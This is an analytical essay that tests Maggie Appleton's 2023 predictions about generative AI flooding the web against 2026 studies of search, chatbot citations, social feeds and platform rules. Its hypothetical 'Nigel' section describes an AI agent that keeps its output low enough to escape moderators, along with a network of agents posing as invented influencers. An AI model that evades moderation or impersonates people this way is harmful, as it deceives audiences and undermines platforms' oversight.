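# Maggie Appleton's 2023 Predictions About Generative AI and the Web, Checked Against What Followed

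## What Appleton predicted and what would count as coming true

Maggie Appleton published the essay *The Dark Forest and Generative AI* in January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and expanded it into a conference talk that she gave several times that year. She had studied cultural anthropology and was then a product designer at Ought, an AI research lab that built tools for working through scientific literature. She expected language models to overwhelm search engines and social media with machine-written material, people to retreat into private spaces, and anyone writing in public to face doubts about whether a person had written their words.

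### The dark forest and the cozy web

Her title comes from a theory about why nobody has found intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. The universe may be like a forest at night, which seems empty because anything that makes a noise attracts a predator. The novelist Liu Cixin explored the idea in *The Three-Body Problem*, and Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of Kickstarter, applied it to life online in *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet* (2019). He thought people were going quiet in public online spaces because being visible there invited attack or exploitation. His essay offered no measurements, and in a later piece, *The blessing and the thirst*, he described it as an account of his own struggle to be himself online.

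The writer Venkatesh Rao replied five days later, according to the dates in Metalabel's collection of writing on the theory. In *The Extended Internet Universe*, he used the name "cozyweb" for the group chats, Slack workspaces, private groups and email that people were withdrawing to. People there paste text and screenshots to one another, and outsiders can't search these spaces or easily get in. Rao also proposed that an online space can be any two of free, open to the public and good, but not all three.

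Appleton's *The Dark Forest and the Cozy Web* combined the two ideas in one drawing, with the public web as the forest and private chats as burrows underneath it. Erin Kissane, in *Against the Dark Forest*, traces the idea mostly to technology insiders, and ties the anxiety behind it to people whose standard of living depended on their online personas. People in that group could mistake their own retreat into private chats for a general one.

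### The essay, the talks and the deadline

Appleton (2023) wrote that the forest was "about to expand" but gave no date. She first gave the talk in Toronto in April 2023, then in Sydney in October and Brighton in November, and twice more in 2024. The transcript on her site mixes these versions. Parts of it clearly date from April 2023, but the section on Facebook spam, with its "crab Jesus" picture that drew over 200,000 engagements, was added in 2024. In those later examples she describes what was already happening, so they don't count as predictions.

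Appleton's Sydney talk, *The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI*, describes possible futures "roughly over the next five to ten years", which means by 2028 to 2033. On her own site she looks five years ahead and declines to predict any further. Neither period has ended as of December 2026, so a prediction that has not come true cannot yet be counted as failed. She set shorter periods for a few claims. She gave platforms "a few years" to update their filters, and thought that publishing in text, audio and video together would mark someone as human for only another 6 to 12 months.

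### The predictions and their tests

Appleton set no thresholds, so the tests have to come from her wording.

| Prediction | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content floods search and social media | Machine-made text and images form a large and growing part of what people newly publish | The share stays small, or peaks early and falls back |
| The flood drowns the signal | Generated material dominates the results and feeds that readers actually see | Ranking and moderation keep most of it out of sight |
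| People retreat further into private spaces | Public posting declines faster after 2022 than before | The old trend continues unchanged, or reverses |
| Good writing goes behind paywalls | Authors close off their work and name AI scraping as the reason | Good writers stay in the open, or charge only because they need the income |
| People doubt one another's realness and must prove it | Readers suspect strangers by default, and sites start asking for proof | Suspicion stays confined to obvious bots |
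| Meeting in person gains value | People meet because they distrust what they see online | They meet no more than before, or for unrelated reasons |
| Models train on their own output | Generated text fills the training data, and accuracy suffers | Developers keep it out, or use it without harm |
| Personal models filter the web | Most people read through an assistant that works for them | In 2033 most people still open pages and feeds directly |

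The first two rows cover different predictions. Appleton's programme note for Sydney said the volume of low-quality content was "about to explode", which concerns how much people publish, while her essay described noise that would "drown out any signal", which concerns what readers can find. A web of mostly machine text could still serve readers well if search engines ranked human writing higher, and a small amount of machine text could do a lot of damage if it appeared at the top of every results page. Counting pages in an archive therefore tests the first prediction but provides little evidence about the second.

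She also made the second claim more strongly in some places than in others. On her site, the noise only makes the signal "difficult" to hear, and the filters eventually catch up, but in Sydney she said that content generators "murder" Google Search. If the web was clogged in 2024 and cleaner by 2026, that would refute the essay's version and support the milder one.

Appleton expected a large volume of generated text because it was cheap to produce. ChatGPT then cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and she calculated that a hundred 1,000-word articles would cost two cents. The correct figure is 20 cents, or slightly more, since English words average more than one token each. Her argument still holds, because 20 cents is tiny compared with a writer's wages.

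### Nigel

Platforms have long experience of catching spam, and easily produced text alone would only give them more of it to catch. To show why she expected their filters to fail this time, Appleton invented Nigel, the author of a book called *Why Nepotism is Great*. Nigel gives an AI agent access to his social media accounts and tells it to promote the book. An agent is a language model that plans a task and carries it out with other software. Nigel's agent schedules tweets based on the book's text and reworks them for LinkedIn and Facebook. It sends a weekly newsletter for six months, republishes each issue on Medium, makes TikTok videos and a 24-part YouTube series, and generates podcast episodes in Nigel's voice. Then it finds other people who write about nepotism and starts replying to them.

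The agent limits its output to what a very keen author might manage, to avoid alerting the moderators. Appleton estimated that about 1 percent of people in Nigel's position had the energy for such a campaign before, and that with agents 99 percent could run one, though she added that not all of them would. Each account would look normal on its own, but together they would produce a flood of content. She then imagined lobbyists for gene editing running a thousand agents as invented influencers who appear on each other's podcasts, and called this "almost doable right now".

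The Nigel claim is hard to test. Much of the evidence on her slides was crude, such as the 16,000 LinkedIn results for "as an AI language model", a stock ChatGPT phrase that people had pasted in without noticing. She expected filters to deal with most of this material, so finding more of it wouldn't support the claim. Finding accounts that passed as ordinary people until a leak, an experiment or a platform's investigation exposed them would support it. Finding none would prove little, since successful ones stay hidden.

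Nigel also poses a problem for Appleton's own remedies, because he could meet any reader for coffee and a machine would still be writing his newsletter. She even thought the agent might write better than he does, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's "sea of pedestrian takes". In the talks, she answered that generated text falls short even when it is accurate, because the model cannot check its claims against the world, has no fixed place in society, and gives the reader nobody to get to know. A study that found machine-written articles as reliable as human ones would therefore address only part of her objection.

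### Trends that were already under way

Several of the predictions extend trends that began before ChatGPT, most clearly the retreat into private spaces. In 2019 Rao had already been watching the cozyweb grow "for several years", and Appleton wrote in her early note that "we have all retreated" there. A fall in public posting since 2022 therefore proves little unless the pace changed or people say they left because of generated content. In *Dead Forest Theory*, an essay from an AI-assisted section of his newsletter, Rao says AI "did not produce this transition", though it made public text more valuable to collect and gave people less reason to write any. Appleton also expected group chats to start vetting newcomers to make sure they were human. That prediction is easier to check because the practice would be new.

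Paywalls were already spreading too. In 2019, Rao was moving two newsletters to Substack as a bet against the ad-funded web. Appleton added a motive. AI companies scrape open pages, the author gets nothing for it, and somebody else can train a model to imitate the author's voice. She thought it "very possible" that all the best writing would go private as a result. She pointed to Reddit's new charges for data access and Twitter's minimum of $42,000 a month. Sites that block AI companies' crawlers are better evidence for this than subscriptions, which have many causes.

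Websites were asking visitors to prove they were not robots long before 2022, and Appleton acknowledged the dead internet theory, the once-fringe claim that machines produce most online activity. Speaking in Brighton, Appleton (2023) predicted in *The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI* that doubt would become the default, saying that "we will assume everyone is an agent until proven otherwise". She called this the reverse Turing test, after Alan Turing's test in which a machine tries to pass as a person. The essay lists five ways to pass the reverse test, including telling stories rich in local detail and turning up in person.

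Some of her evidence on this point was shaky. She told the Sydney audience that academic reviewers could identify abstracts written by ChatGPT only about 30 percent of the time. The figure seems to come from a 2022 study by Catherine Gao and colleagues. If so, she gave roughly the share that reviewers missed as the share they caught. On her own site, Appleton reports that the reviewers caught 68 percent and missed 32 percent. They also mistook 14 percent of the genuine abstracts for machine-written ones.

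One of the five ways is also a negative forecast. Appleton considered having companies or other institutions certify people as human, and judged the idea open to abuse and "ultimately impractical". Wide adoption would refute the claim that it is impractical, but not the claim that it is open to abuse. She was still unimpressed by the time of the talks, when there was an existing example in Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scans people's eyeballs and issues each of them a digital credential.

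Appleton's prediction that people would meet in person more is the hardest to attribute to AI. She expected people to favour live events and move back to cities, but both were likely after the pandemic even without language models. An employer that returns to face-to-face interviews because candidates fake their video calls is better evidence than high attendance at conferences.

Appleton's prediction about the training loop has two parts. The first, that models would learn from text written by other models, was close to certain, and she said in 2023 that it was already happening. Her example was a Google answer stating that an egg can be melted, which Google had taken from the question-and-answer site Quora, which had got it from ChatGPT. The second, bolder part is that training data would become "completely divorced" from the real world. That part is wrong if models trained on the later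 web get facts right more often than their predecessors did, however much generated text they took in. In Brighton she added that researchers would run out of real-world training data within five years, so by late 2028.

Appleton expected a model on the reader's side, probably in the browser or the operating system, to filter the web. It would debunk claims, find original sources and make browsing the "raw web" seem absurd. A search engine that puts its own AI summary above the results only partly fits that description, because the company decides what the summary is for.

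### What she thought models could not do

The essay also describes the models of the day, mostly with hedges. Appleton wrote that models could not "(yet)" reason like a human, and that their writing was never original "(at least for now)". These were not predictions, so later progress does not count against her as a forecaster, though it does weaken her advice, because several of her five ways depend on the limits she described.

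Appleton made other statements without hedging. She wrote that models could not consult external sources, but by April she was describing agents that searched the web, ran code and made up for the models' lack of recent knowledge. She also made a testable prediction, that no language model would be able to keep up with internet slang and memes.

### What she has written since

*Faking William Morris, Generative Forgery, and the Erosion of Art History* (2024) describes how Appleton filled a shopping cart on Etsy, the online marketplace, with prints sold as the Victorian designer's work before it occurred to her that he might not have made them. Reverse image searches turned up no originals, and close up she saw the warped leaves and blurred edges typical of an image generator. The same shops also sold genuine reproductions. This is one anecdote, but it bears on her forecast because it concerns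 visibility. Her search for Morris led her to fakes, and she did not recognise them at first, though she had been warning audiences about generated content for a year. She worried that future models would learn from such pictures, and about what would happen if no law ever required labels and watermarks on generated images. She had earlier dismissed a different remedy, certifying people, and the piece does not reverse that view.

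Appleton's later essay, *A Treatise on AI Chatbots Undermining the Enlightenment*, is about chatbots that flatter their users and leave them passive. This worry is more about private conversations with a model than about the material it publishes. She kept giving the dark forest talk until November 2024, with new examples but the same predicted futures. She doesn't present any of the essays or notes listed on her site as a revision of the forecasts.

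## How much of the web and of search results is machine-written

In 2026, estimates of how much of the web AI had written ranged from a tenth to about half. Most of them are defensible, because the researchers counted different things. Some counted every page a crawler could reach, while others counted only new pages. Only some included text that a person wrote and a model then edited. The researchers used AI-text detectors, which estimate from patterns in a text whether a language model wrote or edited it. A few corrected for the detectors' mistakes, but others reported the share flagged without correcting for errors.

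### Reading the figures

AI writing is less common across all web pages than among new ones, because the total includes older pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI in 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, but in 35 percent of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and those pages may not be typical.

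The estimates also depend on whether they include text that AI only edited. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counted a new website if AI had generated its text or helped with it. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted a site only if models had generated most of its prose. To check that their method ignored editing, the *DeGenTWeb* team at the University of Southern California had models polish the text of 328 human-written sites. The method wrongly counted at most three of them in any trial.

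Then there are the detector's own errors. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of AI texts that it misses. If *p* is the true share of AI text, the flagged share *f* combines the AI texts that the detector caught with the human texts that it flagged by mistake:

f = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

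p = (f − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Graphite, a marketing agency, found that the detector it used in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) labeled 4.2 percent of human-written articles as AI-written and 0.6 percent of AI-written articles as human-written. If that detector flags 50 percent of articles as AI-written, correcting for these errors changes the result little, to (0.50 − 0.042) / (0.994 − 0.042), or about 48 percent. If it flagged only 5 percent, the true share would be below 1 percent.

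Individual flags are also less reliable when AI text is rare. In an example from He and Govindan, 5 percent of sites are mostly AI text, and a detector catches all of them but has a false positive rate of 1 percent. Out of 10,000 sites, it flags 500 correctly and 95 wrongly, so about one flag in six is a mistake. Their method classifies each site using 15 of its pages together, which lowered the false positive rate to 0.12 percent on sites archived in 2014.

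A correction needs accurate error rates, and these vary with the text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a detector called Open Pangram to a false positive rate of 1 percent on sample texts, then ran it on web pages archived before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. It flagged 4.5 percent of the English pages and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language.

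Newer models cause the opposite error. After the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, He and Govindan's method caught none of 67 sites they made with it. The method also missed every site they generated with recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector recognised the Wix text, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000.

### What the studies found

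In the largest of these studies, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, taken from January 2019 to August 2026. They kept pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, and ran two detectors on the English pages and one on the rest. They used pages from before 2022 to measure how often the detectors raised false alarms, and collections of known AI text to measure how much the detectors missed. After correcting for both, they estimated that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

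Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and reported the share flagged as machine-written without correcting it. Dolezal and colleagues took the earliest Internet Archive copy of each page in their sample. Graphite's follow-up, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), covered only articles.

| Study | What the researchers counted | AI share | Correction for detector errors |
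|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | About 24% | Both kinds |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | None |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | None |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, mid-2025 | About 35% | None |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites first archived in early 2026, mostly machine-written | 20.9% | None, but few false positives |
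| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Nearly 50% | False positives only |

Word counts, which don't depend on a detector, also suggest that machine-written text has become more common. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in early 2023, and so were words typical of model output, such as "delve" and "testament". People may have picked up some of these habits themselves, so the counts can't be used to measure the size of the increase.

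#### Why 10 percent and 24 percent?

The Pew figure and the estimate by Visokay and colleagues come from the same archive, one month apart, and both teams used Open Pangram. Language makes the gap harder to explain, because the machine-written share is higher among English pages (32.8 percent) than among pages with no English (17.0 percent). The figures to reconcile are therefore 10 percent and 33 percent.

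AI text that the detector misses accounts for a little of it. Open Pangram missed about 28 percent of the English AI text in one test collection. Putting that into the formula, with a false positive rate of 1 percent to match what Pew saw on old pages, raises the estimate from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

Page length probably explains more of the difference. The 500-character minimum removed 42 percent of the archive, and AI text was about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that, without this filter, Open Pangram would flag 13 to 19 percent of English pages. Pew's 10 percent falls below that range, although they write that the range "brackets" it. The two teams also set the detector's threshold differently, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

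#### Has growth levelled off?

Graphite found that the AI share of new articles barely changed from early 2025 to early 2026, the period in which Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up. Both could be right, because an archive takes time to fill with new pages. Suppose new pages replace a fifth of the archive each year. If AI writes 25 percent of the new pages and 5 percent of the existing ones, the overall share rises by 4 points a year, a fifth of the difference. If AI later writes a steady 50 percent of new pages and 15 percent of the existing ones, the overall share rises by 7 points a year. These inputs are illustrative, but the results are close to the measured rates of 4.6 and 8.1. If the AI share of new pages has levelled off, growth in the overall share should slow as the two shares converge.

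The plateau may also come from detectors missing more machine-written text over time. He and Govindan found that 25.0 percent of sites first archived in early 2025 were mostly machine-written, and that the share then dipped. They suspect that their detector missed text from newer models, and Graphite's figures could have the same problem.

The acceleration also depends on an assumption. When a detector flags more pages, either AI text has become more common or the detector is raising more false alarms. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the false alarm rate shifted only once, after 2021. When they let it keep shifting in a small trial, the final AI share ranged from 9 to 22 percent, with a decline near the end. Every study shows a large rise since 2022, but the current level and the recent pace are much less certain.

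### What readers find in search

Machine-written text is more common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, the measure on which Google built its search engine, which scores a site by how many well-linked sites link to it. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages on the lowest-ranked sites, which include small businesses such as pizza restaurants and dog walkers, and on 11.6 percent of pages on the highest-ranked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. But links are only a rough guide to what people read, so search results are a better test of Appleton's claim that noise would drown out the signal.

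Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 titles from the how-to site wikiHow. Of the 18,169 sites in the results that had enough text to judge, 13.6 percent were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 44 percent of the searches, and in the top twenty for 64 percent. Machine-written sites ranked almost as high as other sites, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. That comparison covers only sites that reached the top twenty, so it can't show how many machine-written sites Bing had kept out of them.

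Graphite found that people had written 86 percent of the articles that ranked in Google's results. Machines had written the other 14 percent, almost the same share as in the university study of Bing. Graphite's business gives it an interest in how Google ranks articles, but the agreement between the two studies makes its figure more credible.

Roughly one result in seven is a lot, but it is far below the nearly half of new articles that Graphite found to be machine-written. Google may be filtering out generated pages, or it may favour older sites, which people wrote. Either way, the figures don't support Appleton's claim in Sydney that content generators would "murder" Google Search. There is more support for her milder claim that the noise makes the signal difficult to hear, since most of the how-to searches returned at least one mostly machine-written site.

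Many of these sites use an older site's address. Two-thirds of the machine-written sites in the Bing results had existed before 2023. One of them, CGS.org, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. He and Govindan also traced 18 sites, with more than 290,000 posts in total, to one advertising account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The agent in Appleton's Nigel example was less conspicuous, because it published no more than a keen author could.

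In March 2024, fourteen months after Appleton's essay, Google banned "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to gain search rankings and offering readers little of value. The policy applies whether people or software write the pages. Google said the following month that this policy and changes to its ranking had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 percent. The figure is Google's own, and it doesn't separate machine-written pages from other poor ones. The policy's timing fits Appleton's expectation that platforms would need a few years to update their filters.

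### AI answers and what they cite

In May 2024 Google began placing AI-written answers above its search results in the United States. These answers are a company-run version of the personal filter that Appleton imagined. Other companies offer chatbots that search the web and cite what they find.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four of these chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They retrieved 19,154 of the pages the chatbots cited and classified about 16 percent as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 percent for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7 percent for Google's Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT. Their detector missed 31 percent of 105 articles from sites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-written. If it missed AI-written pages at the same rate among those cited, the true overall share would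 be about 23 percent.

The chatbots as a group cited machine-written pages about as often as such pages appeared in ordinary search results. These citations aren't necessarily errors, because a generated page can be accurate, but they show that the chatbots were poor at the job Appleton had in mind, which included tracing claims to their original sources.

AI answers may also reduce the supply of good pages to cite, because readers who get an answer immediately have less reason to visit the source. Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, built a mathematical model of this process. In it, a publisher stays open to AI crawlers as long as

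r(1 − e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ

Here θ is the quality of the publisher's work, and *e* is the share of its value that the search company keeps by answering the question itself. Search visits bring in revenue *r* per unit of quality, alternatives such as subscriptions bring in ω, and closing the site to crawlers has a fixed cost κ. As *e* rises, income from visits falls and closing becomes more attractive. The best publishers close first, because the gain from closing grows with quality while the cost stays the same.

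This resembles Appleton's prediction that the best writing would go private, but the motive here is lost visits rather than the scraping and imitation she stressed. The result follows from the model's assumptions and can't establish that publishers behave this way. Peyronnet cites some evidence that fits the result, that about 25 percent of the thousand most popular sites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10 percent of the top million. But popular sites aren't necessarily the best ones, and large publishers that blocked the crawlers lost traffic.

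### Whether the text is worse

Appleton expected a "sea of pedestrian takes", and Dolezal and colleagues tested several versions of that worry on monthly samples of new sites from August 2022 to May 2025. They used software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. Pairs of AI texts scored 0.070, which is 33 percent higher than the 0.053 for pairs of human texts, and the samples became more alike in months with more AI text. Both scores are low, so the loss of variety is modest. The difference in tone was larger, with AI texts scoring more than twice as high for positive sentiment.

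The share of false claims, however, didn't rise significantly as AI text spread, although 75 percent of the Americans the researchers surveyed believed it had. To measure this, the researchers extracted factual claims from the pages and paid 50 people to check them. They also found no significant loss of variety in style, although 83 percent of respondents believed style had become less varied. Their measure of style compared short runs of letters, so it could easily have missed the kind of habit that Bestvater and colleagues counted.

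With fewer than three years of monthly data, a small decline in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The AI share also rose almost steadily, so anything else that was changing at the time could produce the same correlations. The accuracy result matters less to Appleton's argument than the variety result, because she said generated text would fall short even when it was correct.

### Models that learn from models

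AI companies train their models partly on filtered text from Common Crawl, so the first half of Appleton's prediction about training has very probably come true. The second half, that training data would become "completely divorced" from the real world, has less support. The best-known evidence for it is *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), which trained a series of small models, each on text generated by the one before, and found that the output deteriorated over successive generations. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) kept the original human data and added generated text to it, and found that the errors stopped building up.

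The web is closer to the second experiment, because old human pages remain available as machine-written ones are added. Dolezal and colleagues add that the later stages of training mostly use purpose-made material, which the state of the web hardly affects. They consider it an open question whether models deteriorate when trained on the output of many different models, as they would be on the real web.

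Visokay and colleagues suggest that future models could write less like people and more like earlier models. Detector results so far suggest the opposite. A detector used by He and Govindan, which gives lower scores to text that looks machine-made, scored typical pages from Wix's AI tool at 0.86 in 2025 and a human-like 0.97 in 2026. These scores are evidence only about style, since the detector doesn't check facts.

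### The dead internet theory

The dead internet theory, which spread from a forum post in 2021, claims that machines dominate the internet. That was still false for web pages in August 2026, when Visokay and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the pages they studied had no AI text. The claim is much closer to the truth for new articles. These findings don't cover social media, most of which Common Crawl can't reach.

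People sometimes defend the theory with counts of automated traffic, such as those from Cloudflare, a company that handles requests for many websites. These counts measure how often software requests a page, not who wrote it. A crawler that fetches a recipe written by a person still adds to the automated total. The 71 snapshots that Visokay and colleagues used contain 194.9 billion page captures, all of which began as automated requests, although people had written most of the pages.

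## Social media feeds and the move to private spaces

People usually call the generated material filling their feeds "AI slop", meaning low-effort text, images or video published in bulk. The programmer Simon Willison helped popularise the word in May 2024, arguing that unwanted AI content needed a name just as unwanted email had needed "spam". Merriam-Webster made "slop" its 2025 word of the year, as 凤凰网's *先生成后治理* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, mentions.

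AI-generated material was on Facebook before most people had a word for it. Researchers at Georgetown and Stanford studied more than 100 pages that regularly posted AI images, sometimes dozens of times a day, of log cabins, grandmothers with birthday cakes and children with implausibly good paintings. Many of the pages were running scams or spam. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Facebook's algorithm often appeared to be boosting the posts.

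### Why slop pays

Many platforms share advertising income with people whose posts hold an audience. Generated videos cost so little to make that someone can post hundreds and earn a living from the few that spread, whereas someone who spent a day making a video needed it to do well. Michigan Public (2025) described a maker of AI cat videos whose earnings jumped after he added popular "Italian brainrot" characters, such as a shark in Nike sneakers. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, estimated that YouTube channels devoted to low-quality generated videos had drawn about 63 billion views and earned about $117 million a year, according to TechNave's *Study finds over 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*. Kapwing had to estimate the earnings because YouTube doesn't publish what each channel makes.

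*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand slop, points out that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram fund slop through their creator payments and build their own AI tools, while also trying to limit slop.

*Measured from the feed* (2026) combined two measurements with figures from six other providers to estimate that about 6.2 billion AI videos are made each year, about 3.8 billion of them by xAI's Grok Imagine. The total includes private and unposted videos, so it doesn't measure what people see.

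### How much of the text is generated

GPTZero, a company that sells an AI-text detector, publishes a running estimate of the share of AI text on five platforms. In June 2026 it put LinkedIn at 39.5 percent and Reddit at 4.8 percent. The same page has a countdown to the day when the whole internet will be AI. The countdown extends recent growth until it reaches 100 percent, and is best read as advertising.

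A rival company, Pangram, studied the posts people see while scrolling. It collected about a million posts of at least 50 words between April and June 2026 from users of its browser extension who agreed to share their results. The Decoder published the percentages of posts that Pangram's detector classified as fully AI-generated.

| Platform | GPTZero, all text | Pangram, 50 to 250 words | Pangram, over 250 words |
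|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 39.5% | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 22.3% | 28% | 31% |
| Substack | 16.8% | 12% | 10% |
| X | 9.0% | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 4.8% | 3% | 13% |

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*) that these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install a detector are likely to mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but the figures could also be too high if people install a detector because their feeds are already full of AI text.

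Gillham's *LinkedIn AI Content Study* (2026) reports a much higher figure for LinkedIn. Gillham, who runs the detector company Originality.ai, searched LinkedIn for posts on nine topics in July 2026 and classified 81.2 percent of 5,000 as likely AI. Searches turn up posts that few people read, while a feed gives more weight to popular ones. The companies also used different detectors, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure how much AI content LinkedIn's ranking keeps out of feeds. The evidence for Facebook is weak. *Study of 8k Posts Suggests 40+% of Facebook Posts are AI-Generated*, also from Originality.ai, put the AI-generated share of long posts at 41 percent in November 2024, but its 8,885 posts covered six years, an average of about 120 a month.

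The platforms diverged early. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on about 2.4 million posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share flagged as AI-generated rose from 1.8 to 37 percent on Medium and from 2.1 to 39 percent on Quora, but only from 1.3 to 2.5 percent on Reddit. The starting figures predate ChatGPT and are probably mostly false positives. If so, only about 1 percent of Reddit posts were AI-generated almost two years after ChatGPT's release.

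### Why Reddit differs from LinkedIn

Sarah Gilbert's *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026) credits Reddit's unpaid moderators with keeping the internet human. Gilbert studies online communities and helps moderate AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about the past. Reddit promotes posts that collect upvotes, and earlier posts have longer to collect them, so a quick answer tends to beat a careful one that took hours to write. The AskHistorians team therefore deletes every answer that isn't in-depth, including jokes and bare links, to make room for careful ones. It has extended that approach to generated text, which is even faster to produce.

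Besides moderation, Reddit's low average owes a lot to short conversational replies, which few people bother to generate with AI. Replies made up 72 percent of what Pangram scanned on Reddit, and people had written 98.1 percent of them, PPC Land reports. Among posts that start a thread, the AI share was 11.6 percent. If we compare only long posts, the gap between LinkedIn and Reddit shrinks from eightfold to about threefold.

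LinkedIn also encouraged AI-written posts by keeping a "Write with AI" button in its post editor for years, making the tool less prominent only in 2026. Its users have a career reason to post often. Pangram concluded that people are more willing to let AI write for them in professional settings, under their own names, than on casual or anonymous sites. These users resemble Appleton's Nigel, a real author with a machine doing his publicity, more than a network of fake accounts. The data can't show how many of them have handed over the whole job, as Nigel did, and how many paste in a draft and post it themselves.

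### Short video

For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing staff opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos in its feed. They counted 294, or 59 percent, as AI slop. In an earlier test on YouTube Shorts, 104 of 500 videos, or 21 percent, were slop. According to The Decoder, the first 16 Shorts contained no slop, and the share rose after that.

These were single accounts with no viewing history, tested at different times, and Kapwing's definition of slop included low-quality compilations with AI scripts as well as generated footage. The 59 percent is what TikTok showed one new account, and a regular user could see a very different share because the app adjusts to what people watch. Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos featured under popular tags, where the share of slop varied widely by subject. It was 57 percent in the children's category and 35 percent in science and education,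 but 1.3 percent in fashion.

AI content was less common in search results than in the new feed. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) recorded top TikTok search results in Spain, Germany and Poland on two days in June 2025. AI imagery appeared in 18 to 40 percent of results for history, depending on country and day, and in 3 to 17 percent for health. Search Engine Journal cites a count of more than 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube and TikTok, of which 5.3 percent were identifiably AI-generated. Any AI-generated videos that the researchers failed to recognise would raise that share.

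### What the platforms have done

YouTube has done the most to stop low-quality videos from earning money. In 2025 it broadened an existing rule that barred people from earning on "repetitive" videos. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* reports that in January 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under its inauthentic content policy, though critics said the crackdown also caught legitimate creators who never show their faces. According to 凤凰网, Google researchers described how YouTube removed 130,000 low-quality channels in six months.

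TikTok relies more on labels and user choice. It had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, and it lets users choose to see more or less of them. Pinterest has added filters for generated images. Fortune (2026) reported that LinkedIn introduced a "Seems like AI slop" button in July 2026 and was then blocking hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day. About a million people had used the button by late August, according to a later Fortune (2026) article.

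In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI released a Sora app with a similar feed a few days later. Mark Zuckerberg has described generated content as the third phase of social media, after posts from friends and posts from creators. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website in spring 2026. People had been publishing videos there at a rate of about 22 million a year, so a lack of willing creators doesn't explain the closure.

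By October 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was saying that the company needed stronger defences against slop, as Hutchinson reported in *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed* (2026). On 2 December Meta announced that people must label realistic AI images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram. Meta will limit the reach of unlabelled posts and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). The rule targets deception but doesn't limit how much AI content people can post. They can still share any number of labelled posts showing invented war veterans, and obviously unreal cartoons don't need a label.

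Platforms have to recognise AI-generated material to enforce their rules on it, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, identifies this as a significant barrier. It also found that few platforms stop people from earning money on AI content. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI images or video in 24 percent of misinformation posts on TikTok and 19 percent on YouTube, most of them unlabelled.

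Most of these measures arrived two and a half to four years after Appleton's essay, about when she expected them. No platform has published figures that would let outsiders compare its feed before and after them.

### Uploads and demand

AI-generated models make up one in six of the 3D models on CGTrader, a marketplace for models used in games, films and 3D printing, but bring in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. The average human-made model therefore earned about 18 times as much as the average AI one. Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Has Spoken*, takes the revenue figures as proof that AI-generated work has almost no value. AI models may earn less partly because they are cheaper or have had less time to sell. Still, 20 percent of surveyed buyers said they had tried AI and found it not good enough, and only 4 percent of those who buy models for 3D printing said it worked well.

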